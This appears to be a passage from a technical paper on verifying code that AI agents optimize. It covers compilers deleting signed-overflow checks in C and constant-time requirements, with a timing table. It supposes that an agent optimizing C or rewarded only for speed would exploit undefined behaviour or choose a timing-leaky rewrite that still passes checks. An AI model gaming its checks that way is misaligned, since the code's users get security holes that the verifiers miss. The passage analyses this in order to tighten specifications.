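The second line is meant to catch overflow. If n is 1,073,741,824, the multiplication wraps around to zero on most computers, zero is less than n, and the program stops. But C leaves overflow of signed integers undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that assumption, the size is less than n only when n is negative, so the compiler can replace the check with a test for negative n. The program then reserves no memory for a billion items and writes past the end. D'Silva and colleagues describe a similar case and note that deleting such checks has caused exploitable vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. An agent optimizing C code could use the same rule, and Alive2 would accept the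 result.

Security properties can make any of these relations stricter. Running time as such can't be one of them, but constant timing can. Let trace(p, k) be the list of branches and memory addresses that the rewrite uses for public input p and secret k. The requirement is

trace(p, k₁) = trace(p, k₂) for every p and every pair of secrets k₁ and k₂

This compares the rewrite with itself, not with the reference program, so it doesn't limit how fast the rewrite can be. Times in the next table are in nanoseconds.

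| Version | Time if the secret bit is 0 | Time if it is 1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| First rewrite | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Second rewrite | 40 | 60 | No |

An agent rewarded only for speed and correct results would choose the second rewrite. To rule it out, someone has to add the requirement and mark which inputs are secret, because running the reference program shows what it returns for a key but not that the key must stay hidden.
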